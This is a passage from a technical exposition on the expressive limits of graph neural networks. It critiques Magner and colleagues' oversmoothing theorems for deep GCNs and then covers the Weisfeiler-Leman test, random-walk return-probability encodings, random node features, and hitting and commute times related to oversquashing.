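over all sets S of nodes with total stationary probability at most 1/2. The denominator is at most n times the size of S. Since each pair of nodes shares an edge with probability at least ℓ, about ℓ times the size of S times the number of nodes outside it is a lower limit for the numerator. The nodes outside S make up at least a constant fraction of the graph, because together they hold half the stationary probability and no single node holds more than a constant times 1/n. The ratio Φ therefore stays above some positive constant. Cheeger's inequality states that 1 − λ₂ is at least Φ²/2, which keeps λ₂ away from 1. By the bound on mixing times in the first section, O(log n) steps then bring every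 entry of P^K to within 1/n² of its limit.

Cheeger's inequality does not rule out eigenvalues near −1, which can also stop a walk from settling. Dense graphs have no such eigenvalues, though the proof omits this. Any two nodes have at least about ℓ²n neighbours in common, so a walk goes from any node i to any node j in two steps with probability at least about ℓ²/n. Every two layers therefore multiply the distance between the distributions of walks from different starting nodes by at most about 1 − ℓ². This gives O(log n) mixing without Cheeger's inequality.

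Finally, let H₀ and H₁ be the two embeddings and π₀ and π₁ the stationary distributions. The triangle inequality gives

|H₀ − H₁| ≤ |H₀ − π₀| + |π₀ − π₁| + |π₁ − H₁|

in every entry. Depth makes the first and last terms O(1/n²), and the degree profiles control the middle one.

Theorem 3 uses the same three terms to give a condition under which the network can tell the two models apart. If the pair is δ-separated, π₀ and π₁ must differ by at least about δ/n in some entry, and adding layers cannot remove that difference. Noise below δ/(2n) is too small to hide it. For δ = 0.0714 and 1,000 nodes, this allows noise of up to 3.6% of a typical entry. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a classifier that pools many entries can tolerate more noise.

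### From close embeddings to wrong guesses

Noise turns each embedding into a random point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 2ε. If the centres of the two cubes differ by Δ_j in coordinate j, the cubes share a fraction

Π_j (1 − |Δ_j|/(2ε))

of their volume. A point in the shared part says nothing about the coin, and a point outside it gives the coin away. The best classifier therefore errs with probability equal to half the shared fraction. If every entry differs by 1/n² and ε = 1/n, the fraction is (1 − 1/(2n))^n, or about 61%, and the classifier errs about 30% of the time.

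Theorem 2 as printed is missing a factor of one half. Its lower bound on the error probability approaches 1 for large ε, but a classifier that guesses at random is wrong only half the time.

In ordinary samples, degrees fluctuate by about √n, which moves the entries by about n^(−3/2), more than 1/n². The shared fraction would then shrink like e^(−c√n) for some constant c, making the bound useless. To avoid this, Magner and colleagues alter one of the graphs. They add edges between nodes whose degrees are too low compared with their counterparts in the other graph, and remove edges between nodes whose degrees are too high, until almost all degrees agree to within a constant. This changes roughly √n edges per node, out of a number proportional to n, so the altered graphs still converge to the same graphon.

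The error bound therefore applies to altered models and may not hold for the originals. The preprint says that models in the Theorem 4 family have identical degree distributions, but only their mean degrees are equal. With 1,000 nodes, the degrees in the first group have a standard deviation of about 14 under (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and about 12 under (0.7, 0.5, 0.1). A very deep network with identity inputs outputs every node's degree, up to a common factor. In exact arithmetic, a classifier could therefore identify which model generated a large graph from the spread of the output entries, however deep the network is.

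The proof has a gap even for the altered models. Up to about n^(1/2+γ) nodes still have degrees that are wrong by up to about n^(1/2+γ), and the proof treats their effect as negligible. But when ε is of order 1/n, the proof's estimates imply that these nodes could multiply the shared fraction by a factor as small as roughly exp(−n^(2γ)), which slowly tends to zero. Slightly larger noise would fix this, and a more careful alteration of the graph might too.

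For positive δ, the error bound (1 − δ/(2εn))^n is approximately exp(−δ/(2ε)), which stays constant only if ε does not shrink as n grows. The noise would then be about n times as large as the entries. The conference paper remarks that the error stays constant when ε is much larger than 1/n, but that condition is too weak. With δ = 0.0714 and noise ten times as large as a typical entry, the bound is about 3% for 1,000 nodes and 3 × 10^(−16) for 10,000. At realistic noise levels, the only pairs that remain hard to tell apart are those with δ = 0 or with δ tending to zero as the graphs grow.

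### Weights and activation functions

Magner and colleagues handle weights and a nonlinearity σ by using the fact that the numbers in the network are small. They bound the sum of absolute values in each column of the input matrix. The identity matrix satisfies this bound, but an ordinary feature that is around 1 at every node does not, because its column adds up to n. On a dense graph, one round of averaging then spreads each column over many nodes and leaves entries of order 1/n. If σ is smooth, with σ(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero, it is almost linear for entries this small, so the proof can replace it with the identity function and absorb the error.

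The proof uses the error estimate σ(x) = x(1 + O(x²)), which requires the second derivative of σ to be zero at zero. This holds for the hyperbolic tangent but not for every function the theorem allows. According to the preprint, an extended version would cover Swish, x/(1 + e^(−x)), whose second derivative at zero is 1/2. With a second-order term, the error in each entry can reach about K/n² over K layers. At logarithmic depth this is below n^(−3/2), so the main bound for δ = 0 still holds, but the finer O(1/n²) bound behind Theorem 2 would need another argument.

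The conditions on the weights are also too strict as stated. The norm of a weight matrix here is the largest sum of absolute values in any column, and the conference paper requires the *sum* of these norms over all layers to stay below a fixed constant E. Identity matrices have norm 1, so a network with K of them violates the condition once K exceeds E. If K norms add up to at most E, their product is at most (E/K)^K, which at logarithmic depth shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. Unless the inputs are enormous, every embedding then goes to zero whatever the graph, making Theorem 1 trivial. The proof appears to need only that each norm, and the product of the norms up to each layer, stay bounded, which holds for identity weights.

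The proof also contains a smaller error. It assumes that each column of P sums to almost exactly 1, but under (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) the columns sum to about 1.08 in one group and 0.92 in the other. Weighting each node by its stationary probability fixes the argument, because averaging cannot increase a column's weighted total.

Theorems 1 and 2 exclude the ReLU because it is not smooth at zero. The linear result still applies to ReLU networks if no weight or input is negative, since the ReLU then changes nothing. Magner and colleagues have no theorem for ReLU networks with weights of both signs, which training normally produces. Such networks do not always behave like linear ones. In the example in the section on node embeddings, large weights of mixed sign kept the ends of a path distinct at any depth.

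### Experiments on block models and molecules

Magner and colleagues tested the exceptional pair on 200 graphs of 1,000 nodes, 100 from each model. They trained ReLU networks with two, four, six and eight layers on 80% of the graphs for about 50 epochs. With two layers, the loss fell to zero on the training and test graphs, but with enough layers it no longer did. Networks of all depths performed almost identically on the separated pair.

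This pattern agrees with the table above, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The networks for the separated pair were linear and untrained, while those for the exceptional pair were nonlinear and trained. A deep network may do badly on the exceptional pair because it is hard to train, and ruling this out would require training the same networks on the separated pair. The high *training* loss makes this check more important, because Cong, Ramezani and Mahdavi argue in *On Provable Benefits of Depth in Training Graph Convolutional Networks* that oversmoothing need not occur in practice and that deep GCNs can reach very high training accuracy.

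Eight layers is also shallow for the theorem. In the idealised calculation, the two models still differ by about 9/n² at that depth. The difference falls below 1/n² at about 15 layers, which is roughly twice the natural logarithm of 1,000.

The preprint is also inconsistent about which pair the experiment used. Its text specifies the base model (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and τ = 0.05, which gives (0.7, 0.5, 0.1), but the figure caption gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.1), where every node has an expected degree of 0.4n. The caption's values would make δ equal to 1/7, twice the value for the supposedly easy pair, and Theorem 3 would predict success at large depth. The caption is probably a misprint. If it is correct, the failure of the deep networks is evidence against the theory's explanation.

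The second experiment used MUTAG, a dataset of 188 nitroaromatic compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations. Magner and colleagues selected 80 compounds by size, 27 positive and 53 negative. Networks with two or three layers could separate the classes, but the training loss of networks with four or five layers settled at a high value. A loose reading of the theory would suggest this result, because the degree distributions of the two classes overlapped heavily.

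However, the preprint says that each selected graph has at least 1,067 nodes and treats this as the large-graph regime. MUTAG molecules have at most a few dozen atoms. They are also sparse, since an atom has only a few bonds however large the molecule. The theorems therefore do not apply, and a rise in training loss on 80 small graphs could again be a plain failure of optimisation. The abstract of the journal version, *Fundamental Limits of Deep Graph Convolutional Networks for Graph Classification* (2022), claims only that the experiments give some indication that similar degree profiles make real classes hard to distinguish, even outside the theory.

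### How much of the result carries over to real networks

The assumption W ≥ ℓ makes the average degree grow in proportion to the number of nodes. In Cora, two randomly chosen papers are linked with probability only about 0.0015. When degrees average about four, they commonly vary by two or more, so the stationary distribution does not approach a smooth profile. Sparse graphs can also have bottlenecks that slow mixing well beyond log n steps. Magner and colleagues leave sparse graphs to future work.

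Finite precision is a weak justification for the noise. At ε = 1/n the noise is as large as the entries, whereas ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. With ε at 10^(−7)/n, the bound exp(−C/(εn)) becomes exp(−10^7 C), which is effectively zero. A more plausible source of imprecision, which the theorems do not model, is that a classifier trained on a few hundred graphs cannot place its boundary exactly.

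The convergence in Theorem 1 doesn't depend on the noise and is the more solid part of the work. The argument is sound for identity inputs and weights on dense graphs with δ = 0, where the embeddings keep only the models' degree information. The models (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.5, 0.1) can be told apart by their second eigenvalues, but deep averaging removes the contribution of those eigenvalues.

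Magner and colleagues suspect that exceptional pairs have measure zero, so that two graphons picked at random would almost never form one. But people do not choose models at random, and every model in which all nodes have the same expected degree forms an exceptional pair with every other such model. These models include all constant graphons and all versions of the symmetric two-community model from the previous section.

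As a possible remedy, Magner and colleagues mention work on replacing P with the transition matrix of a related walk on the same graph, so that even a linear GCN could separate most pairs. For example, suppose each step goes to a neighbour with probability proportional to the neighbour's degree. The stationary probability of a node is then proportional to its degree times the sum of its neighbours' degrees. For (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), n times this probability is about 1.33 in the first group and 0.67 in the second. For (0.7, 0.5, 0.1), the values are about 1.37 and 0.63. The difference between the two models therefore remains as depth increases, although the new walk will have exceptional pairs of its own.

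Another approach is to combine several kinds of averaging in one network. *Understanding the Representation Power of Graph Neural Networks in Learning Graph Topology* finds that standard GCNs, even with several layers and nonlinearities, are poor at learning graph moments, which reflect paths of different lengths. A modular network that combines different propagation rules was able to distinguish even small graphs generated by different random models.

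### The role of the embedding dimension

The theorems so far give the network one embedding coordinate per node, far more than real networks have. *The Role of Dimension in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Magner, 2021) shows that a smaller dimension d does not enlarge the set of pairs that no deep GCN can separate. For every d up to n, that set is exactly the pairs with δ = 0.

One half of the proof repeats the argument above. The bound on the difference between two embeddings involves the column sums of the input matrix but not the number of columns, so pairs with δ = 0 stay hidden at any dimension. The other half constructs a network with a single useful coordinate. Give each node the input π₀(v) − π₁(v), the difference between its stationary probabilities under the two models. After many layers, the graph embeddings differ by about

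Σ_v (π₀(v) − π₁(v))² ≥ δ²/n,

which is large enough to count as a difference when entries are of order 1/n. (Magner's version scales the input up by n.) This proves that a suitable network exists, but it is not a recipe for one, since the input already encodes both models and each node's place in them. The construction also uses identity weights, which break the limit on the sum of the norms that the definition of the class imposes.

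Dimension matters more when there are many models to choose from. Suppose the graph comes from one of k models, each equally likely, and every pair is δ-exceptional. Magner proves that, if d is large enough, any classifier errs with probability at least

1 − (d log₂(1 + δ/(nε)) + 1) / log₂ k.

In this argument, the noisy embedding is a message about which model produced the graph. Each coordinate varies over a range of about δ/n and has noise of size ε, so by a standard result on communication channels it conveys at most log₂(1 + δ/(nε)) bits. Identifying one of k models takes log₂ k bits. If the embedding conveys fewer, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate.

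If δ/n equals ε, each coordinate conveys at most one bit. For 1,024 models, the bound is then 1 − (d + 1)/10, which is 50% at d = 4 and zero at d = 9. For a million models, it reaches zero at about d = 19. The dimension must therefore grow at least in proportion to log k, which is a mild requirement. For two models, the bound is never above zero, which is consistent with the finding that changing the dimension does not change which pairs are inseparable.

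A *particular* network can fail to distinguish many more pairs of graphs than the whole class does. In the linear case, a deep network with a fixed input matrix F of d columns cannot distinguish two graphs if (π₀ − π₁)F = 0. The entries of π₀ − π₁ also add up to zero, so the differences the network cannot detect form a space of at least n − d − 1 dimensions. With 1,000 nodes and ten columns, that is 989 of the 999 possible dimensions. But a difference picked at random would almost never lie exactly in this space, just as a random point in a room almost never lies exactly on a given plane. Magner concludes that a network needs very little design to separate almost all pairs.

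Magner also considers graphs whose nodes have colours, which could stand for types of atom. Two models share the same graphon but draw the colours from different distributions, and each colour has its own input vector. Let t be the distance between the colour distributions, as defined for mixing times. One can pair the two colourings so that only about a fraction t of the nodes differ in colour. Magner uses this to derive that the degree patterns for which a deep GCN cannot tell the two colourings apart span a space of at least about (1 − t)n dimensions.

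A deep linear GCN can still distinguish random graph models whose colour distributions have different means. It outputs the average colour vector, weighted by degree, and on a large dense graph that average is close to the mean of the colour distribution. For example, if 70% of the nodes are carbon in one model and 80% in the other, a coordinate that is 1 for carbon and 0 otherwise comes out near 0.7 for the first and 0.8 for the second, whatever the degrees.

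## Return probabilities and the graphs that averaging cannot separate

Weisfeiler and Leman published the 1-WL test, a procedure for comparing graphs, in 1968. If all nodes start with the same features, a message-passing network cannot separate two graphs that the test fails to separate, whatever its weights and even with exact arithmetic. Some of these pairs still differ in their return probabilities, the chances that a random walk is back at its start after a given number of steps.

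### The 1-WL test

The test gives all nodes the same colour, then refines the colours in rounds. A node's new colour records its old colour and how many neighbours of each colour it has. On the path a–b–c without self-loops, the first round separates b, which has two neighbours, from a and c, which have one, and later rounds change nothing. To compare two graphs, one runs the test on both and counts the nodes of each colour. If the counts ever differ, the graphs are not isomorphic, meaning that no renumbering of the nodes turns one into the other. If they always agree, the test is inconclusive.

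A message-passing layer computes a node's new embedding from its old embedding and those of its neighbours, using the same function at every node. If all nodes start with the same features, two nodes that share a colour after t rounds of 1-WL also share an embedding after t layers. This is true at t = 0 because all the features are equal. If it is true for t, then two nodes that share a colour after t + 1 rounds also shared one after t rounds, and their neighbours' colours after t rounds match one for one. The next layer therefore has the same inputs at both nodes and gives them the same embedding. This holds for all weights and nonlinearities, so no such network can separate two graphs that 1-WL cannot.

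Some architectures reach this limit, but a GCN built on P falls far short of it, because a constant feature stays constant on every graph. *On Graph Neural Networks versus Graph-Augmented MLPs* (Chen, Chen and Bruna) considers models that multiply the features by powers of P or S and then process each node separately. Without informative features, these models cannot distinguish a graph in which every node has degree 2 from one of the same size in which every node has degree 3, although the 1-WL test can do so in one round. The 1-WL test also separates almost all pairs of random graphs, so it mostly fails on unusually regular graphs.

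### What the test counts

Dell, Grohe and Rattan (2018) prove in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman* that 1-WL fails to separate two graphs if and only if every tree has the same number of homomorphisms into both. A homomorphism from a pattern F to a graph G maps each node of F to a node of G so that every edge of F lands on an edge of G. Several nodes of F may land on the same node of G, so a homomorphism from a path is a walk.

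The proof represents each colour by an unfolding tree. Its root is the node itself, the root's children are the node's neighbours, their children are the neighbours' neighbours (including the original node again), and so on for t levels. Two nodes share a colour after t rounds exactly when their unfolding trees of depth t have the same shape. Each homomorphism from a rooted tree T into the graph that sends the root to node v corresponds to one level-preserving map from T into v's unfolding tree. The total number of homomorphisms from T is therefore

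Σ_U (number of level-preserving maps from T to U) × (number of nodes whose unfolding tree is U).

If two graphs have the same number of nodes of each colour, these sums agree for every T. Conversely, Dell and colleagues show that the equations for all trees T together determine how many nodes have each unfolding tree.

Counting homomorphisms from paths gives the number of walks in a graph. These counts are weaker than 1-WL because a path is a special kind of tree. Counting homomorphisms from cycles gives the number of closed walks, which end where they began, and together these counts determine the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix A. Closed walks can reveal differences that 1-WL misses because a cycle is not a tree.

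### Two triangles and a hexagon

The standard example compares two separate triangles with a six-node cycle. Both graphs have six nodes, each of degree 2. In every round of 1-WL, all nodes have the same colour and two neighbours of that colour, so they are never distinguished. A tree with m edges also has the same number of homomorphisms into either graph, 6 · 2^m, since its root can map to any of six nodes and each further node to either of two neighbours. Message passing with constant features therefore gives both graphs the same embedding.

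The return probabilities differ after three steps. Two of the eight equally likely three-step walks from a node of a triangle go round the triangle and back to the start, so the return probability is 1/4. The hexagon is bipartite, so a walk on it is never back at its start after an odd number of steps.

| Steps | Two triangles | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0 |
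| 4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 5 | 5/16 | 0 |
| 6 | 11/32 | 11/32 |

The even rows agree because identifying opposite nodes of the hexagon gives a triangle, and a walk on the hexagon can reach the node opposite its start only in an odd number of steps. With a self-loop at every node, as in the walk that a GCN uses, the three-step return probabilities still differ, at 1/3 for the triangle and 7/27 for the hexagon.

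Averaging cannot isolate the return probability. After three layers, the value at a triangle node is 1/4 of its own feature plus 3/8 of each of the other two nodes' features. The value at a hexagon node is 3/8 of each neighbour's feature plus 1/4 of the opposite node's. The layer outputs only the sum of these terms, which is the same on both graphs if all features are equal.

With constant features, the matrix min(A², 1), which links nodes with a common neighbour, does not separate the pair, because each row sums to 3 in both graphs. Chen, Chen and Bruna remark that this matrix would separate them. Adding self-loops before squaring makes the idea work, because each row sum is then the number of nodes within two steps, which is five on the hexagon and three on a triangle.

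### Return probabilities as input features

A direct remedy is to compute the return probabilities in advance and add them to each node's input features. The random-walk structural encoding (RWSE) of node i is the list P(i, i), P²(i, i), …, P^K(i, i). Relative random-walk probabilities (RRWP) keep the whole matrices, so every pair of nodes has a list of values P^k(i, j). *DiPhon* (2026), a method for generating graphs, adds RRWP to its node and edge features, using the return probabilities on the diagonal for the nodes.

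These encodings matter most for graph transformers, in which every node can attend to every other node. Basic attention has no access to the edges, so the encodings have to supply the graph's structure. *Homomorphism Counts as Structural Encodings for Graph Learning* (Bao, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares several models on ZINC, a set of 12,000 molecules with one chemical property to predict. The table gives the mean absolute error. The last column uses MoSE, the paper's own encoding, which here counts homomorphisms from seven- and eight-node cycles and from the patterns formed by merging nodes of those cycles.

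| Model | No encoding | RWSE | MoSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without edges between nodes | 0.606 | 0.361 | 0.347 |
| Message passing (GIN) | 0.243 | 0.122 | 0.118 |
| Graph transformer | 0.195 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Transformer with message passing (GPS) | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.062 |

Return probabilities cut the error by about 40–50% in every row, which is good evidence that they are useful. The improvement is only weak evidence that the 1-WL limit was the obstacle, because atoms have informative features and 20-step walks also bring in information from beyond the reach of a few message-passing layers.

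At a larger scale, the gains depend on the task. Stoll, Müller and Morris (2025) trained transformers with about 16 million parameters on six tasks in *Generalizable Insights for Graph Transformers in Theory and Practice*. For finding bridges, which are edges whose removal disconnects part of the graph, the F1 score was 55 with only the adjacency matrix, 87 with RWSE and 99 with RRWP. On a large molecular dataset, RWSE reduced the error by less than 1% and RRWP by about 3%. On an image dataset, RRWP did worse than no encoding. RRWP also needs memory proportional to the square of the number of nodes.

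### Estimating return probabilities with random features

A network can also estimate return probabilities by message passing. Give each node i an independent random number z_i with mean 0 and variance 1, average k times, and multiply the result at each node by the number it started with. The expected product is

E[z_i (P^k z)_i] = Σ_j P^k(i, j) E[z_i z_j] = P^k(i, i).

For j ≠ i, the expectation of z_i z_j is zero, so contributions from other nodes cancel on average, leaving only the node's own number returning after k steps.

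*Random Probing for Structural Self-Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Peltonen, Bilgi and Atasu, 2026) builds this product into a layer called DIAL. Its random numbers are 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the variance of the estimate is the sum of P^k(i, j)² over all j ≠ i. For three steps on a triangle, the variance is 2 · (3/8)² = 9/32. The standard deviation is therefore 0.53, about twice the return probability of 1/4. On the hexagon, where the return probability is 0, the standard deviation is 0.59. Averaging over 100 independent draws reduces these standard deviations to about 0.05 and 0.06, which is small enough to distinguish 1/4 from 0.

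With A in place of P, the same product estimates the number of closed walks from a node, which for three steps is twice the number of triangles containing that node. Peltonen and colleagues report that DIAL counts cycles better than other methods based on random features and requires much less computation than architectures that process subgraphs or tuples of nodes.

### One network for graphs of every size

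Random features can do more than estimate return probabilities. Continuous random numbers almost surely give each node a unique identifier, so for any fixed graph size, a suitable network can approximate every function of the graph. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (Nerem, Black and colleagues, October 2026) proves that this does not extend to a single network that must work at all sizes.

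Suppose a network's output changes by at most L times the largest change in any node's input, with the same L for every graph. ReLU networks with fixed depth and weights have this property if they take the average or maximum over neighbours and then average the final node embeddings. If each node has d random features between 0 and 1, rounding each feature to the nearest midpoint of m equal intervals moves it by at most 1/(2m). The network's expected output therefore changes by at most L√d/(2m), however large the graph is. So for large m, m^d random colours work almost as well as continuous features, even on graphs with more than m^d nodes, where some nodes must share a colour.

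The counterexample combines many copies of the triangles and the hexagon. Gadgets that work like a parity check link the copies, so a classifier that cannot tell the triangles from the hexagon in even one copy cannot tell the two large graphs apart. A copy fails if all six triangle nodes share a colour and all six hexagon nodes do too. With q colours, each of these events has probability q^(−5), so both occur with probability q^(−10), which is 1/1024 for two colours. With 10,000 copies and two colours, only about one random colouring in 17,500 avoids failure in every copy, compared with 84% of colourings when there are three colours. In general, the number of colourings a classifier needs grows at least as fast as exp(cn/q^10) for some constant c > 0, so adding colours helps far more than trying more colourings.

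A single network can estimate the return probability for a fixed number of steps on graphs of every size. Two colours are enough, and the variance above is never more than 1, so the number of draws needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the size of the graph. Nerem and colleagues give another example, a method that detects any fixed tree pattern with k nodes. It uses k colours and needs at most about (k^k/k!) ln(1/α) attempts for a failure rate of α. For instance, a path of four nodes fits in the hexagon but not in a triangle. With four colours and 50 attempts, the method finds this path with 99% probability, and it never reports a path that is not there.

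Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained networks to find bridges on graphs of 16 or 32 nodes and tested them on graphs of 512 nodes. Constant features gave exactly 50% balanced accuracy, and more colours gave better results. When they rounded the random features of an existing network to two values without retraining it, its accuracy on a benchmark of logical formulas fell from 98.68% to 98.62%.

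### What walk probabilities miss

Return probabilities are weighted homomorphism counts. A homomorphism from a k-node cycle that sends one chosen node to i is a closed walk v₀, v₁, …, v_(k−1), v₀ with v₀ = i. The walk takes one step from each of these k nodes, so its probability is the product of 1/d(v₀), 1/d(v₁), …, 1/d(v_(k−1)). Adding these products over all such homomorphisms gives P^k(i, i). Bao and colleagues use this identity to show that RWSE is a special case of MoSE with weights of 1/degree.

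Since cycles are the only patterns involved, return probabilities can also miss differences that 1-WL detects. Airale, Longa and colleagues (2025) give an example with cycles and paths in *Simple Path Structural Encoding for Graph Transformers*. Any node of a hexagon has the same return probabilities, at every walk length, as the middle node of a seven-node path. In both graphs, a walk from that node gets at most three steps away. It always moves outwards from distance 0 and inwards from distance 3, and at distances 1 and 2 it moves either way with probability 1/2. The 1-WL test separates the two nodes after four rounds, when the ends of the path first affect the colour of its middle node. Bao and colleagues found a similar failure in a ZINC molecule, where RWSE gives the same values to certain atoms in two different chemical groups.

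Stoll and colleagues prove that, on whole graphs too, RWSE and 1-WL each separate some pairs that the other cannot. RWSE confuses some pairs of non-isomorphic trees, for example, while 1-WL separates all such pairs. It therefore makes sense to use return probabilities together with message passing.

The full matrices in RRWP are strictly more informative than their diagonals. For example, the diagonal of P is zero on every graph without self-loops, while the rest of the matrix gives all the degrees. But Airale and colleagues show that the values P^k(i, j) for a single pair of nodes never identify the graph around them. They propose counting simple paths, which visit no node twice. If an edge joins i and j, the number of simple paths with k edges between them, for k of at least 2, equals the number of (k + 1)-node cycles that contain the edge. No power of a matrix gives these counts, so Airale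 and colleagues approximate them, which takes much more computation than P^k.

Even the full matrices of walk probabilities cannot separate two graphs that the 2-WL test, which colours pairs of nodes, fails to separate. In each round, the new colour of a pair (u, v) records the colours of (u, w) and (w, v) for every node w. Lichter, Ponomarenko and Schweitzer (2019), in *Walk refinement, walk logic, and the iteration number of the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm*, show that after t rounds the colour of a pair determines the number of walks of each length up to 2^t between its nodes.

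A well-known pair of this kind is the rook's graph and the Shrikhande graph, each with 16 nodes. In the rook's graph, the nodes are the squares of a 4 × 4 chessboard, and an edge joins two squares in the same row or column. In both graphs, every node has degree 6 and any two nodes have exactly two common neighbours, so A² = 4I + 2J, where J is the matrix of ones. Every higher power of A is then a combination of I, A and J with the same coefficients in both graphs, so all nodes in both have the same return probability at each length, such as 1/18 after three steps. MoSE separates the two graphs, which differ in the links among a node's six neighbours. These links form two triangles in the rook's graph and a hexagon in the Shrikhande graph.

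### How long the walks must be

A difference in return probabilities helps a model distinguish two graphs only if the encoding includes walks long enough to show it. *A Weisfeiler-Leman Characterization of Global-Attention Graph Transformers for Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) compares one long cycle with a set of separate four-node cycles. Their return probabilities first differ at four steps, where they are 3/8 for the long cycle and 1/2 for the four-node cycles. Without an encoding, the transformer's training loss stayed at the level of random guessing. Its outputs for the two graphs were still identical when the encoding included walks of up to three steps, and began to differ when it included four-step walks.

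The same work describes a harder pair, in which each graph has ten nodes on each of two sides and every node has degree 4. In one graph, node i on the left has edges to nodes i, i + 1, i + 2 and i + 5 on the right, with the numbering wrapping around from 10 to 1. In the other, the edge to i + 3 replaces the edge to i + 2. Walks of up to eight steps do not separate the graphs. A direct calculation from the eigenvalues shows that ten-step walks do, but the number of closed walks from each node differs by only two, out of 4^10 = 1,048,576 walks that start there.

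Small differences like this are typical when a walk has only just become long enough to distinguish the graphs. The return probabilities for two 50-node cycles and one 100-node cycle first differ at step 50, when a walk can go all the way round a 50-node cycle. Both are then about 0.11, and they differ by 2^(−49), which is too little for 32-bit arithmetic to tell them apart. At step 400 the difference is about 9% of the return probability. Message passing can have the advantage here. Stoll and colleagues cite a result that random walks need on the order of n steps to separate some pairs of n-node graphs that 1-WL separates.

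### Comparing and reading whole walks

Return probabilities record only where a walk ends, but other methods use the nodes along the way. The classical random-walk kernel scores the similarity of two graphs by counting pairs of walks, one from each graph, whose nodes have the same sequence of labels. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Walking* (Kriege, 2022) shows that the walks from two nodes never distinguish them if they have the same 1-WL colour, and sometimes fail to distinguish them even if their colours differ.

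A node whose two neighbours have degrees 1 and 3 has two one-step walks and four two-step walks, and so does a node whose two neighbours both have degree 2. Without labels, walks can only be counted, so walks of up to two steps cannot distinguish these nodes. Two rounds of 1-WL can, because the unfolding tree also records which walks share their first step. The classical kernel loses more information by pooling the walks from all nodes. Kriege groups them by starting node, scores how closely the groups match, and proves that with a small further change the kernel is as expressive as 1-WL. In classification tests, such kernels matched the usual Weisfeiler-Leman kernel and sometimes beat it.

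*Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (2025) extends the comparison to neural networks by defining a version of the WL test that refines each node's colour using the coloured walks that end there. If all nodes start with the same colour, this test cannot separate the triangles from the hexagon, because every node has 2^k walks of length k, all with the same colours.

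A network can overcome this limit if its input also marks when a walk revisits a node. *Learning Long Range Dependencies on Graphs via Random Walks* (Chen, Schulz and Borgwardt, 2024) introduces NeuralWalker, which samples walks that never step straight back and passes each one to a sequence model of the kind used for text. For each position in the walk, the input shows which earlier positions were the same node and which were its neighbours. Such a walk always returns to its start after three steps on a triangle but never does on the hexagon, so one sampled walk is enough to separate the two graphs, whereas using the return probability required averaging over many random draws.

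A walk that visits every node reveals every edge through these markings, and so determines the graph. Chen, Schulz and Borgwardt use this to prove that walks of at least 4n³ steps can separate any two non-isomorphic graphs with up to n nodes, given enough walks and a flexible enough sequence model. Their theorem omits the condition that the graphs be connected. This condition is necessary because a walk on two separate triangles looks exactly like a walk on one. The walks in the theorem are also far longer than those used in practice. For a molecule with 23 atoms, 4n³ is 48,668, while NeuralWalker's longest walks, used on graphs with thousands of nodes or more, had 1,000 steps.

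Shorter walks explore local structure inefficiently. A walk needs about 2k steps to visit all k neighbours of the centre of a star, while one message-passing layer collects them all at once. NeuralWalker therefore combines walks with message passing. Removing message passing raised the error on ZINC from 0.088 to 0.116 in a version with a simple convolutional sequence model, but only from 0.085 to 0.090 with the stronger sequence model Mamba. The full model did best on tasks with larger graphs. On an image-segmentation benchmark with about 480 nodes per graph, it scored 0.491, against 0.444 for the best earlier method.

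## Hitting times, commute times and the loss of distant information

Oversquashing depends on the routes between two nodes as well as the number of steps. Many short routes help information get through, while a single edge that everything must cross holds it back. In 2023, two groups working at the same time linked this effect to commute time, the time a random walk needs to get from one node to the other and back. Black, Wan and colleagues published their result in *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance*, and Di Giovanni and colleagues published theirs in the paper that also bounds influence by matrix powers.

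### Walking times and electrical resistance

The hitting time H(i, j) is the expected number of steps before a walk from i first visits j. Lovász calculates it for some simple graphs. A walk from one end of a path takes k² steps on average to reach the node k edges away. On a cycle of n nodes, it takes k(n − k) steps on average to reach a node at distance k. If all n nodes are joined to each other, it takes n − 1 steps on average to reach any other node.

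Hitting times can differ greatly by direction. Suppose a ten-edge path hangs from one node of a ten-node clique, a set of nodes that are all joined to one another. A walk from the far end of the path takes 100 steps on average to reach the clique, but a walk from the attachment node takes 1,000 to reach the far end, because it keeps returning to the clique. The commute time κ(i, j) = H(i, j) + H(j, i) is the same in both directions, and is 1,100 in this example.

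The effective resistance R(i, j) is the voltage between nodes i and j when every edge is a resistor of one unit and one unit of current enters at i and leaves at j. Resistances in series add up, so on a tree R(i, j) is the distance between i and j. Parallel routes lower it. If i and j are joined by k paths that share no edges and have length at most l, then R(i, j) is at most l/k.

Chandra, Raghavan and colleagues proved in *The electrical resistance of a graph captures its commute and cover times* that, on a graph with m edges,

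κ(i, j) = 2m R(i, j).

To see why, let h(v) = H(v, j) for a fixed j. For v other than j, a step from v takes the walk to a random neighbour, so h(v) is 1 more than the average of h over v's neighbours. The differences h(v) − h(u) over all neighbours u of v therefore sum to d(v). With unit resistors these differences are currents, so h gives the voltages when a current d(v) enters at every node v and the total, 2m, leaves at j. Similarly, the times H(v, i) are the voltages when the same total current leaves at i. If we subtract these voltages from h, the inflows cancel, leaving a current of 2m from i to j. The voltage between i and j is then 2m R(i, j), and it is also H(i, j) + H(j, i).

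A self-loop carries no current, so it doesn't change resistance. It does lengthen the commute time, and the sum of all degrees then replaces 2m in the identity.

### Two cliques and a bridge

The example graph is two ten-node cliques joined by a single edge, the bridge. It has 45 + 45 + 1 = 91 edges. The resistance between two nodes in a ten-node clique is 2/10, so the resistance between two nodes on opposite sides, neither of them an endpoint of the bridge, is 0.2 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.4. The last row of the table shows a separate graph, a path of three edges, for comparison.

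| Pair of nodes | Distance | Resistance | Commute time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-bridge nodes in one clique | 1 | 0.2 | 36 |
| The two ends of the bridge | 1 | 1 | 182 |
| Non-bridge nodes on opposite sides | 3 | 1.4 | 255 |
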